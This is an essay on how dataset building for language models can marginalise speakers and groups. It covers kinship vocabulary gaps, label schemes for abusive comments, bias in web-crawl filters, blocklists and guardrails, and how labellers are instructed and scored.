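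Some of these failures had nothing to do with kinship. Llama never used Korean script, and the scoring accepted only listed spellings. The study also left out the strongest closed models. But the Hindi errors show a pattern. Across five matched pairs of relatives, the models were on average 43 percentage points more accurate for the father's side of the family than for the mother's, although the gap for GLM-5.1 was only 3 points. *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026) describes a similar mistake in an Urdu story by a DeepSeek model, which called a mother's mother by the word for a father's mother. The paper attributes this to the English concept "grandmother" leading the model to whichever Urdu word is most common. That explanation fits the errors, but the stories alone can't confirm it.

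Mistakes like these can also make people seem less credible. Suppose an asylum officer reads in translation that a woman's elder brother was arrested, and later that he is three years younger than she is. The officer may decide she is lying, even though she used the correct word both times.

The design of a language model can favour some languages too. Models process text in pieces that are often shorter than words, and the usual method chooses these pieces by how frequent they are. Models that use this method need more training text to perform equally well in languages that build long words from many meaningful parts. Splitting words between those parts reduces the amount of extra text needed. White and Cotterell found in 2021 that the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, predicted words best when the verb came first in the sentence, an order that few languages use.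 Dataset builders can't redesign the Transformer, but they can at least mark where the parts of a word begin and end.

### Finding the missing words

Kinship is the easiest place to start because anthropologists have studied it for so long. Khishigsuren and colleagues combined features such as the relative's gender and age and the speaker's gender into concepts, and kept the 198 for which they had evidence from real languages. Their resource covers 699 languages, but it contains only 1,911 words, against 37,370 gaps, where a language has no word for a concept. Much of it comes from George Murdock's 1970 survey, which recorded the distinctions each language makes but not the words. About three-quarters of the languages therefore have no words in the resource. A translation system could use it to detect that Javanese has no general word for "brother", but often couldn't use it to find the right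 word.

The team also asked speakers of ten languages to check and complete the lists. In the eight languages where comparison was possible, Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, had contained only 59.5 per cent of the words. The speakers worked from concepts described in English, and the team accepted only words that an average speaker would understand. This rule excluded *adelphe* and *hermane*, recent gender-neutral words for a sibling in French and Spanish. The rule is sensible for a general dictionary, but it would also have excluded "sexual harassment" in the year Carmita Wood's group coined the term. A dataset builder who wants to include marginalised people's concepts needs to keep a separate list of new words and note who uses them.

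To build the Scottish Gaelic lexicon described in *A Major Wordnet for a Minority Language*, Bella, McNeill and colleagues (2020) gave a professional translator 10,583 English word senses. The translator found existing Gaelic words for 6,576 of them and marked 733 as gaps, including "spoonerism" and "to launder" money. For another 2,393, the translator coined Gaelic words and marked them as new. Gaelic speakers may well want modern vocabulary, but one person coined these words to fill places in an English list. The project recorded only 73 Gaelic words with no English equivalent, and Bella and colleagues acknowledge that starting from English tends to leave out words specific to Gaelic culture.

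*Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by comparing languages in both directions. Workers using the team's tool, LingoGap, see a word with its definition and say whether their own language has a word for that meaning. If it does, they pick the word from a list or add a missing one. If it doesn't, the tool records a gap. The team then repeats the exercise from the other language. For food words in English and Arabic, the two rounds found 608 gaps in Arabic and 1,532 in English. A project that had only translated English words into Arabic would have missed the 1,532 gaps in English, or 72 per cent of the total, though the exact share depends on how many words each starting list contained.

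An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how much an outside list can miss. They asked about kinship in seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia, and found 22 meanings missing from the list of 198, even though that list was based on decades of anthropology.

To remove careless workers, LingoGap keeps only those whose answers agree closely with one another, and an expert settles the remaining disagreements. The weakness of this method is that it could also remove a careful worker whose region has an unusual word for a dish.

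The LiveLanguage initiative, which brings together much of this work, sets out rules for sharing control. Local representatives lead in defining the problem and choosing what resource to build. They get tools and training where they need them, and the intellectual property stays with the local community. The results go into a shared database, the Universal Knowledge Core, which covers more than 2,000 languages, some of them very thinly. These are good rules, but the initiative's partners are mostly universities, which may not speak for everyone who uses the language. The Gaelic lexicon, one of its collaborations, still began with a list of English meanings.

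A fixed list works much less well for emotions. Everyone can agree that a maternal aunt is a kind of aunt, but psychologists disagree about whether "devastated" is a kind of "sad". Jung and colleagues therefore looked for gaps without a list, using language models trained on Korean and English. They measured how close each emotion word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language, expecting a word with no equivalent to have no close neighbour. Given one Korean word with an English equivalent and one without, the method picks out the one without about 81 per cent of the time. For English words, it does so 76 per cent of the time. This could shorten the list that bilingual speakers have to check, but it needs a good model of both languages, which most languages don't have.

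### Labels for people and for abuse

Even categories found in nearly every society, such as women and men, can relate to speech differently in different places. In most studies of English, men drop the g in words like "walking" more often than women do. *Language Technologies as if People Mattered* (Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai, 2024) cites research from Appalachian West Virginia that found the reverse, because women there were less ashamed of the regional dialect. In Cairo, women used one stigmatised pronunciation more than men, partly because men had more access to formal schooling. A dataset builder who recorded only gender would see that women in Cairo spoke differently from men but could easily miss that schooling was part of the reason.

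Some categories are missing altogether. A dataset builder who copies an American form will ask about race but not caste. An Indian labeller who sees that a comment mocks someone's caste can then only record it as "other". Adding the official category "Scheduled Castes" would help, though it groups more than a thousand castes. A yes-or-no question about disability forces deaf people who see themselves as a linguistic minority to choose an answer that misdescribes them. Similarly, if the only labels for abuse are "insult", "threat" and "neither", a comment that praises a wheelchair user for being brave enough to go shopping will count as harmless, even if wheelchair users find it demeaning.

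Transcription rules also act as categories, because they determine which differences in speech are kept. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, treat these rules as a kind of language policy. Their examples include rules that replace local spellings with standard ones and rules that delete honorifics as noise. In a language where an honorific shows respect for the listener, the cleaned transcript would make a polite speaker look rude. The paper is an argument and an audit plan, so it doesn't measure how common such rules are.

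WinoQueer, a test for bias against LGBTQ+ people, took its stereotypes from the people they harm. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults, asking, for example, "What stereotypes or biases about your gender identity have harmed you?" They drew 182 descriptions from the answers and combined them with names and sentence patterns to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to a queer person, and the other applies it to someone straight or cisgender (not transgender). A model without this bias would assign a higher probability to the sentence about the queer person in half of the pairs. Earlier tests had treated being queer as a single yes-or-no trait, or assumed that the same stereotypes hurt everyone in the community, so they couldn't detect prejudice aimed specifically at bisexual people or trans women.

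The researchers controlled part of the scheme. They grouped identities into nine categories, starting from a list in earlier research, and chose which harms in the survey answers were common enough to include. They also limited "gay" to men and non-binary people, while acknowledging that many women call themselves gay. Respondents had to speak English, and many of the recruitment channels were university mailing lists and online groups. WinoQueer shows that a survey can supply the content of a test, but it does not show how much the survey adds, because Felkner and colleagues did not count how many of the 182 descriptions earlier tests had missed.

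### Building a scheme that can change

For the forum that wants to hide abusive comments, the builder could proceed like this:

1. Collect terms first. Ask members of different communities on the forum what kinds of comment hurt them, which ones moderators delete by mistake, and what they call each kind.
2. Draft the labels from these answers, using the members' own words where possible, and show the draft to them.
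3. Add "none of these", with a box for a short explanation.
4. Try the scheme on a few hundred comments, including some that members chose because they expected trouble.
5. Keep a log of everything that did not fit, with the explanations and what the builder decided about each.
6. Revise the labels, try them on new comments, and repeat until the log stops producing new kinds of problem.

Suppose labellers try "abusive" and "not abusive" on 300 comments and choose "none of these" for 24. They say that in 11 of these, friends are using an insult affectionately, in 6, someone is quoting abuse to report it, and the other 7 are in a language they can't read. The dataset's builder should add labels for affectionate insults and reported abuse, and find labellers who can read the other 7 comments.

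Frequency shouldn't decide which concepts get a label. The 11 affectionate insults make up under 4 per cent of the sample, and an even rarer case might matter more to the people concerned. It makes sense to consider how a wrong label would affect the commenter. If the software would delete her post, even three examples in the log may justify a new category.

Tired labellers may choose "None of these" to avoid thinking, which is one reason to ask for an explanation. The builder also can't keep adding labels indefinitely. With 40 labels and 10,000 comments, each label would have 250 examples on average, but rare ones might have perhaps a dozen, too few to train or test software on. The builder can keep the detailed labels in the data and group the rare ones for training.

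### Can local categories be compared?

If every community has its own labels, nobody can say whether abuse is more common on a Kenyan forum than on a Korean one. It is also hard to test one system in 50 languages with 50 different labeling schemes. The usual reply is that dataset builders can match local labels to a common scheme later, but they cannot recover distinctions that nobody recorded.

For labels, the reply mostly holds. Suppose the forum's new scheme finds 1,500 hostile comments and 400 affectionate insults among 10,000, and the builder wants to compare this with an older dataset that used only "abusive" and "not abusive". We can't assume that labellers would have called every affectionate insult harmless under the old scheme. The builder can find out by having people relabel 50 of the 400 with the old labels. If they call 20 of the 50 abusive, the estimate for the old scheme is:

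1,500 + (20/50 × 400) = 1,660 abusive comments

This assumes that they would call all the hostile comments abusive. With a sample of 50, the share of affectionate insults they would call abusive has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is roughly 54 comments, or only 3 per cent of the total, so fifty extra judgements are enough to make the two datasets comparable. Converting in the other direction is possible if the comments still exist, but someone would have to look again at all 1,660 abusive comments and at the rest, which include the other affectionate insults.

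The reply is weaker for vocabularies. Bella and colleagues say that a lexicon built from a language's own dictionaries may be less biased but is "much harder to map a posteriori" to other languages with any precision. They started from English partly for this reason. Linking Gaelic, which has fewer than 60,000 speakers, to WordNet immediately connected it to the many other languages linked there. This benefits a small language, and a builder might reasonably choose this approach if the speakers agree.

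Matching terms across languages later also depends on recording enough information at the start. In Māori, *teina* means a younger sibling of the speaker's own sex, so we need to know the speaker's sex to translate it as "brother" or "sister". If the dataset's builder kept the word but not the speaker's sex, nobody can add the match afterwards.

The Universal Knowledge Core offers a compromise by keeping two layers. Shared meanings go in a common layer that connects the languages, while a meaning found in only one language stays in that language's own lexicon. Khalilia and colleagues give the example of an Arabic word for halal beef. When someone finds the same concept in a second language, the concept moves to the common layer. Until then, the database preserves the word, but software that reads only the common layer will ignore it.

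Using the same categories everywhere doesn't guarantee comparability either. The gender column in the Cairo and West Virginia studies would look identical, but a difference between women and men would have different causes in the two places. A common scheme is still better for things people describe in much the same way everywhere, such as a threat to kill someone. For insults, jokes and family relationships, the builder should start with local categories and budget for the extra labels needed to compare them.

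## Choosing and filtering texts

Good categories can only describe the texts that get into the dataset. The builder of a small collection can pick these one at a time, but many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is menus, privacy notices, computer code and spam, which are useless for training a language model, so builders use software to discard most of the archive. Labellers can't correct mistakes at this step, however balanced the pool, because they never see the discarded pages.

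### From crawl to corpus

C4 is a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. It is one of the few whose reduction outsiders can follow, because Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of it from before and after the main filters:

| Stage | Pages | Words and punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| English pages in the snapshot | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
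| After a stricter language check and rules about length and punctuation | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After a list of banned words | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed about 8 per cent of the remaining pages but 21 per cent of the remaining text. The pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. The rule deletes a whole page for a single banned word, and a long page is more likely to contain one. The rule is therefore more likely to delete a detailed article about cervical screening than a short rude comment.

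Other builders add classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort text. A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles writing the builder already trusts, and a toxicity classifier estimates whether the page is offensive. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out. It also found that developers had become less open about these approaches. Google's report on Gemma gives little detail beyond "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and the reports for ten other models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention filtering out harmful text.

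### Pages in the wrong language

Language identification usually comes first, and it is less reliable on web text than people often assume. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight tools on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, which more than eighty volunteers, mainly native speakers, had labelled. They scored each tool out of 100, combining how much of a language's text it finds with how much of the text it assigns to that language is actually in it. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences. On the web text it scored 68.6, counting only the languages it covers.

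GlotLID's mistakes include labelling a list of English football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Chinese reference to a report on a national park as Hebrew. One of its listed mistakes may be correct. GlotLID labelled a headline about China's repression of Uyghur religion as Uyghur in Latin script. The reference label is Uzbek, but the headline appears to be in Uyghur, written in Latin letters.

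Small error rates can ruin the corpus of a small language. In a comparison covering 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly assigned to the average language only 0.006 per cent of the text in other languages. Suppose a crawl has 100 million pages, of which 1,000 are in a certain small language:

0.00006 × 100 million ≈ 6,000 wrong pages

Even if the tool finds all 1,000 pages in the target language, six in every seven pages of the resulting corpus are in other languages. A model trained on it could produce nonsense that people who don't speak the language mistake for real text.

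Language filters can also make the opposite mistake and delete text that belongs in a dataset. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a quick tool to remove stray English from their own collection, but had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Nigerian Pidgin and two Gaelic languages because the tool misidentified too many lines in those languages as English. Language identification is also less accurate on non-standard English, so C4's rule that a page must be classified as English with 99 per cent probability may have excluded some pages because of their dialect.

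The project treated its labellers well by offering authorship of the paper to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents, which is better than the company merchandise some contributors elsewhere received. But existing tools had chosen the pages for people to label, so some volunteers had almost nothing to work on. Pages in a language that no tool recognises will rarely reach a speaker who could point out the mistake. Large general models didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 scored 66.6 on African languages, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID, although newer models may do better.

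### What counts as good writing

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 shows how a builder's taste becomes a rule. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description:

1. Collect examples of good text from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended.
2. Collect random web pages as examples of poor text.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two apart by their words and phrases.
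4. Use it to give every new page a probability of being "high quality".

The reference texts come from a narrow range of people and websites. Women are underrepresented among Reddit's users and Wikipedia's contributors, and one per cent of the websites in the recommended collection supplied 75 per cent of its pages. Of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia, seven are American presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

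Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest, but they add up. Consider two schools that are otherwise alike. One is in a fully urban county, and the other in a fully rural one. The urban school's area also has a share of graduates 50 percentage points higher and house prices four times as high, which is two doublings. The expected difference in score is:

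6.9 + (0.5 × 5.9) + (2 × 1.0) ≈ 12 percentage points

All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, so many poor rural schools will have outscored rich urban ones.

The score also matched other ideas of quality poorly. News from unreliable outlets scored as high as news from reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Among students' opinion pieces, those containing words such as "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than others of similar length on similar topics. This last result matters most for epistemic justice, because people who testify to what has happened to them usually say "I". Filtering texts by this score therefore gives personal testimony less credibility, even though the builder never decided to do so.

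Text that scores highly can still be harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two quality classifiers of this kind and checked them against word lists and toxicity classifiers. The one based on Reddit recommendations kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that another filter had flagged as harmful, so the filtered text had a higher share of flagged sentences than the original.

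Postcodes are a crude guide to who wrote something. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses website owners' descriptions of themselves to document the effects of English filters. Because the owners chose these descriptions, this approach avoids some of the trouble with making people pick a category.

Defenders of quality filters can fairly say that every selection has a slant, as Gururangan and colleagues agree, and that training on unfiltered spam would help nobody. Builders can still choose reference texts that suit the model's purpose. For a health chatbot, they could add patients' own accounts to the examples of good text, so that the classifier doesn't mark down pages because they sound as if a patient wrote them.

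### Banned words

C4's word list was created to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. That use is reasonable because people lose little if a search box fails to complete "sex education", but using the same list to delete whole pages is much riskier. Dataset builders have borrowed other lists too. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) used a list of about 3.7 million web addresses to find adult pages. Schools normally use this list to control internet access, and it includes some social networks because their users can post adult material.

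Dodge and colleagues grouped by topic 100,000 of the pages that C4's blocklist had removed, and found that only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. They also used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

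The list can't be the only reason such writing is scarce in C4. Pages in African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus. If the list removed 42 per cent of them, they would have made up only about 0.11 per cent without it. Most of the shortage has another explanation. Perhaps the crawl missed such pages or the language check removed them, or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets, fails to recognise the dialect in longer pages. Dropping the list would help, but the corpus would still be far from representative.

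Lists of slurs can match text that isn't hateful. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one drawn from Hatebase, a database of hate speech, and found that its five most frequent matches included "slave", "married to" and "of white". A filter that removes texts containing "slave" will remove a good deal of the history of slavery.

### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed test so far. They took sentences from 102,727 English pages in Common Crawl and identified mentions of gender and world regions. They then ran four pretraining filters on this text: C4's word list (which they call Shutterstock), the Hatebase list, and the classifiers DOLMA and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's output and block what they classify as unsafe: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard,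 and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic project.

The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged. Each ratio is the rate for transgender mentions divided by the rate for cisgender ones, or the rate for women divided by the rate for men.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Ratio | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 1.58 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 1.30 |
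| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| DOLMA | 23.0 | 20.5 | 0.89 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 1.09 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 1.77 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 1.55 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 1.46 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 1.57 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 1.34 |

C4's word list was the only filter that flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. All three guardrails also did this, and their decisions agreed more with that list than with any other filter. Stranisci and colleagues call the combined effect epistemic erasure. The filters remove mentions of marginalised groups before training, and the guardrails then suppress such mentions in the model's output.

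The rates are easy to misread. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so 76.8 per cent is not the share of all transgender mentions that a builder would lose. It is even possible for the ratio to be 1.58 when the list treats both groups alike. Suppose the list flags 30 sentences in every 1,000 about each group, and the other filters flag another 9 about transgender people and another 32 about cisgender people:

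- transgender: 30 ÷ (30 + 9) = 77 per cent
- cisgender: 30 ÷ (30 + 32) = 48 per cent

The exact ratios should be treated with caution, because either the description of the sample or some of the rates must be wrong. If every sentence triggered at least one filter, as described, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100 per cent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3 per cent.

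The gap between women and men has better support, because Stranisci and Hardmeier had earlier measured it on unfiltered text. C4's list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men, a ratio of 1.8. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 3 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the list removed. We don't yet have a comparable figure for transgender people.

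All these counts also concern text about a group, which other people may have written. Dodge and colleagues' dialect figures are closer to measuring whose own writing the filters remove. The distinction matters because a filter that removed every hostile article about transgender people would score very badly in the audit but might do them no harm.

### What human readers would keep

To check whether the systems were right, Stranisci and colleagues had two people read 500 of the sentences. The readers would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep described a film character as a "drag queen" modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which DOLMA had flagged, explained how doctors examine warts.

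The 88.5 per cent is not an error rate for filters in general, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases. Both readers were undergraduate linguistics students on an internship with the team. They gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that the readers would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance. Two people who want to keep nearly everything will often agree even if their reasons differ.

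The readers also answered a different question from the one the filters address, because the researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. A reader could therefore find a sentence offensive and still keep it. Their reasons are more informative than the percentage. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, 54 for their political viewpoint and 16 for their first-person testimony. They wanted to remove 41 that treated sex workers as goods and 32 that objectified people by race.

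Some of these judgements look arbitrary. Two interns judged one sexual advertisement demeaning to sex workers but thought another, for "call girls" in Hyderabad, was worth keeping because it made sex workers visible. An agency probably wrote the second advertisement, so we can learn little from it about what the women would say. Sex workers could have explained the difference better than the interns.

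The strangest result concerns Central America. C4's word list flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences that mentioned it, Qwen3Guard 98.7 per cent and Llama-Guard 95.9 per cent. The appendix gives no cause, but slurs are an unlikely explanation, because DOLMA flagged only 8.1 per cent of the same sentences and the Hatebase list 0.2 per cent. C4's list consists largely of sexual words, so a few pornographic sites may be repeating almost the same text with a nationality in it. If so, the result reflects those sites more than how filters treat Central Americans, and deleting the copies might even benefit Central Americans. Reading fifty of the sentences would probably settle the matter.

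Despite these doubts, builders can no longer claim ignorance of C4's word list. Dodge and colleagues advised against such lists in 2021, so a builder who copies one now without checking what it removes is closer to Maitra's David than to Fricker's ethicist.

### Written sources and spoken knowledge

Filters can only act on what somebody has written down. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the strength of 7,613 languages among their speakers with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little material on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more material than its size would suggest. About 2,000 languages, or 27 per cent, were above the median for strength but below the median for online presence. Khanna and Li describe these as languages with millions of speakers, but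 this describes the group as a whole better than each language in it, because a language's strength only had to be above the median.

Gururangan and colleagues argue that developers treat standard written language as the norm for high-quality data. This puts spoken knowledge at a disadvantage. Suppose an elder knows which local plant is poisonous after rain. Nobody has published this fact, so a Wikipedia editor has no source to cite and leaves it out, and it is then missing from the texts used to train a quality classifier to recognize good writing. If a grandchild records the elder and posts a transcript, the transcript will be short and full of "I" and "you", both of which lowered scores in the researchers' test.

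Written, cited sources are preferable in some ways because a stranger can check a citation more easily than what an elder said, and a model that learned from every confident claim would learn a lot of rumours. These reasons give less support to quality filters that don't check citations, such as GPT-3's, which only checked whether a page resembled trusted ones. A transcript can also include evidence for what it reports, such as who is speaking, how she learned it and who else in the village agrees. Dataset builders could keep these details with the text and use them to judge it, provided that the speaker wants it in a corpus and any licence allows it.

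Knowledge graphs take the preference for established sources further. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and developers use them to make language models more accurate. The best-known open one is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Google researchers have described such graphs as "factual in nature". Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, object that this description hides the people who decide which facts to record. Women make up about 20 per cent of the people described in Wikidata and 13 per cent of active editors across Wikimedia projects. Even if every triple is true, the collection can still give a distorted picture of whose achievements matter.

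Kraft and Soulier compared the language model RoBERTa with two versions that other researchers had enriched with Wikidata. In a test where an unbiased model would choose the stereotyped sentence half the time, all three chose it about 58 per cent of the time. A second measure of stereotyping also hardly changed, while a third gave mixed results. When completing facts about people, RoBERTa was right for 19.4 per cent of those about men and 12.7 per cent of those about women. One enriched version narrowed this gap by about a percentage point and the other widened it slightly. These are small, old models, and Kraft and Soulier call the analysis preliminary, but the results count against the idea that adding facts removes bias.

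A dataset's format can also hide disagreement. An earlier system, Cyc, could not store contradictory claims, so its developers had to choose one view of the world. Wikidata can hold conflicting statements and attach a source to each, but this helps only if whoever trains the model keeps both. A triple classifying a plant as a weed, with no record of who considers it one, will look like a plain fact even if people nearby use the plant as medicine.

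Inviting more people to edit Wikipedia is a limited remedy. The founders of Equalpedia, a German project, got public money to add articles about women and LGBTQ people to Wikipedia. Other editors kept undoing their work, and the founders eventually built their own site. A quality classifier trained on Wikipedia will not learn from that site unless a builder adds it. Kraft and Soulier want people outside these communities to scrutinise the rules for what gets in, and builders to respect groups that would rather not contribute.

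### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping harmful text can hurt the same groups whose text filters remove. A model trained on thousands of advertisements linking a nationality with sex may repeat the link when someone asks about women from that country. The web also contains addresses, threats and instructions for disabling antivirus software. Among sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, each guardrail still labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 "unsafe", out of 257,210. About a third of Llama-Guard's "unsafe" labels concerned privacy, which none of the filters is designed to detect.

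According to Stranisci and colleagues, Longpre and others found in 2024 that filtering toxic text out of training data makes a model less likely to produce such text, but also lowers its scores on standard tests. The model also becomes worse at recognising toxic text, which would be a serious drawback for a company that wants to hide abusive comments on its forum.

Builders have options besides keeping or deleting a whole page. The developers of Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it, and used that information later in training. A builder could also delete only the offending sentence, or require several banned words before deleting anything. Builders can also start from what people want included. The team behind BLOOM held hackathons where language researchers from different communities listed websites worth collecting. This takes far more work than downloading a word list, and the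 participants may have narrow tastes of their own, but somebody has a reason for each choice.

I don't expect any of these methods to satisfy everyone. Some transgender readers will want the insults used against them kept in the data so that a model can recognise abuse, and others will want every insult removed. The builder can at least check what a filter removes before deciding whether to use it.

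### A check to repeat

A builder could run the following check before adopting a filter, and again whenever the filter or the crawl changes:

1. Draw a random sample of pages before any filter has run. Add extra pages that mention small groups or use their dialects, and keep these separate from the random sample.
2. Run each filter on its own, and record which pages it removes and which word or score was responsible.
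3. Compare the removal rates by group and by topic, such as health, law, religion and pornography.
4. Pay readers from the affected groups to judge a mixture of removed and surviving pages, without telling them which are which. Ask what would be lost if the page went and who might be hurt if it stayed.
5. Change the filter, then test it on a fresh sample.

The sample must be fairly large because most filters remove only a small share of pages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between 4.2 and 2.3 per cent, the builder needs roughly 1,400 independent mentions of each group. Copies of the same advertisement should count only once.

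Suppose a word list removes 60 of 1,000 pages about transgender people and 30 of 1,000 pages about other people. The first removal rate is twice the second, but we can't tell from this how many of the removed pages were worth keeping. If the readers judge that 45 of the 60 and 15 of the 30 were worth keeping, the rates of mistaken removal are 4.5 and 1.5 per cent, a ratio of 3. If they judge instead that 15 pages in each group were worth keeping, the rates of mistaken removal are equal, and the whole difference in removals comes from pages the readers didn't want to keep.

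The builder then looks at the 45 pages and finds that 30 were removed because of the word "sex", mostly in phrases such as "sex assigned at birth". Taking the word off the list restores those 30 pages but also lets in 10 pornographic ones. The readers may think this is worthwhile, or they may ask the builder to keep the word on the list but exempt pages about health and law. If the builder cared only about equal numbers, deleting another 30 pages about everyone else would be much faster.

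## Recruiting and instructing labellers

When a labeller marks a comment "abusive", she gives testimony, and the dataset builder decides how far to believe her. Builders usually call this quality control, but their rules for judging labellers' work also determine whose judgement counts. They often set these rules before anyone has read the comments.

### Who decides the answer

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that label pictures for clients. In one Sofia project, workers sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The client's ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, so the list had no obvious place for most of them. They found the task easy anyway, and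 the worker who managed the project said nobody had asked him about it.

Miceli and colleagues explain this through symbolic power, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose a classification that people then accept as natural. Workers at both companies took their doubts to their superiors, and the client had the last word. A reviewer in Buenos Aires remembered being certain of her interpretation until a client corrected it, and then deciding she had been wrong. Some of the refugees may have had doubts they didn't mention, since many spoke little English and the company had proposed the interviewees.

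Some workers noticed when a client's view differed from theirs. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 people, most of them data workers in Venezuela and Argentina. A worker called Gonzalo, whose task was to find hateful posts, said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. On the same platform, a client told workers not to label a certain type of content as racist, and that type included a meme of Jewish figures in an oven.

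Clients may reasonably set a definition. A company that wants to enforce its own rules needs to know whether a post breaks them, and labellers can answer that even if they think the rules are bad. But if somebody presents the answers as a record of what people find hateful, the dataset appears to contain Gonzalo's judgement when it does not.

Builders can also lead workers without meaning to, through their choice of examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 tests of language understanding for which crowdworkers had written the questions. On average, about 73 per cent of the sample questions in the instructions followed the same few word patterns, and so did about 61 per cent of the questions the workers wrote. For questions about the duration of events, every sample contained "how long", as did 88 per cent of the questions in the finished test.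 In a comparison covering two of the tests, the patterns were much rarer in questions collected without samples. These workers wrote questions instead of labelling texts, so the percentages don't apply to labels. But if the only examples of abuse in the instructions are swearwords, labellers will probably look for swearing.

### Scoring the labeller

The platforms that Miceli and Posada studied used software to check workers' answers. The software showed a worker the same item twice and treated a changed answer as spam. It also compared her answers with labels prepared in advance and, according to workers, with the most common answer among her peers.

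Prepared answers can penalise the better-informed labeller. Suppose a builder uses ten check questions and requires eight correct answers. Two of the questions contain reclaimed insults that the builder has wrongly listed as abusive. Two labellers are equally careful, and each gets an ordinary question right 95 per cent of the time. The first shares the builder's misunderstanding, so all ten questions are ordinary to her, and she fails about 1 per cent of the time. The second recognises the friendly use, gets both of those questions "wrong", and has to answer the other eight correctly:

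0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

She fails about 34 per cent of the time, or roughly thirty times as often, because she knows more.

Builders need some checks because some labellers click at random, and nobody can reread 50,000 comments to find them. An item with the instruction "choose 'not abusive' here" catches random clicking without testing anyone's opinion. Repeating an item is also fairly safe because it compares a labeller's answer only with her own earlier one, though she may have had good reason to change her mind. Prepared answers make sense for cases no informed person would dispute, and builders can first ask speakers of the relevant dialects to check those answers for mistakes.

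A worker who fails a check can lose her earnings as well as the job. Instructions collected by Miceli and Posada warned workers that low-quality answers would get them banned and left unpaid. A worker called Juan lost the money in his account when a platform banned him without explanation. He said he could have asked about it in the platform's chat channel, but people who asked questions there got banned. Workers wrote each other guides in Spanish, partly because many couldn't read the English instructions well, and partly to help with giving answers that would keep their scores high. Sharing these guides was generous, but it also looks a lot like testimonial smothering.

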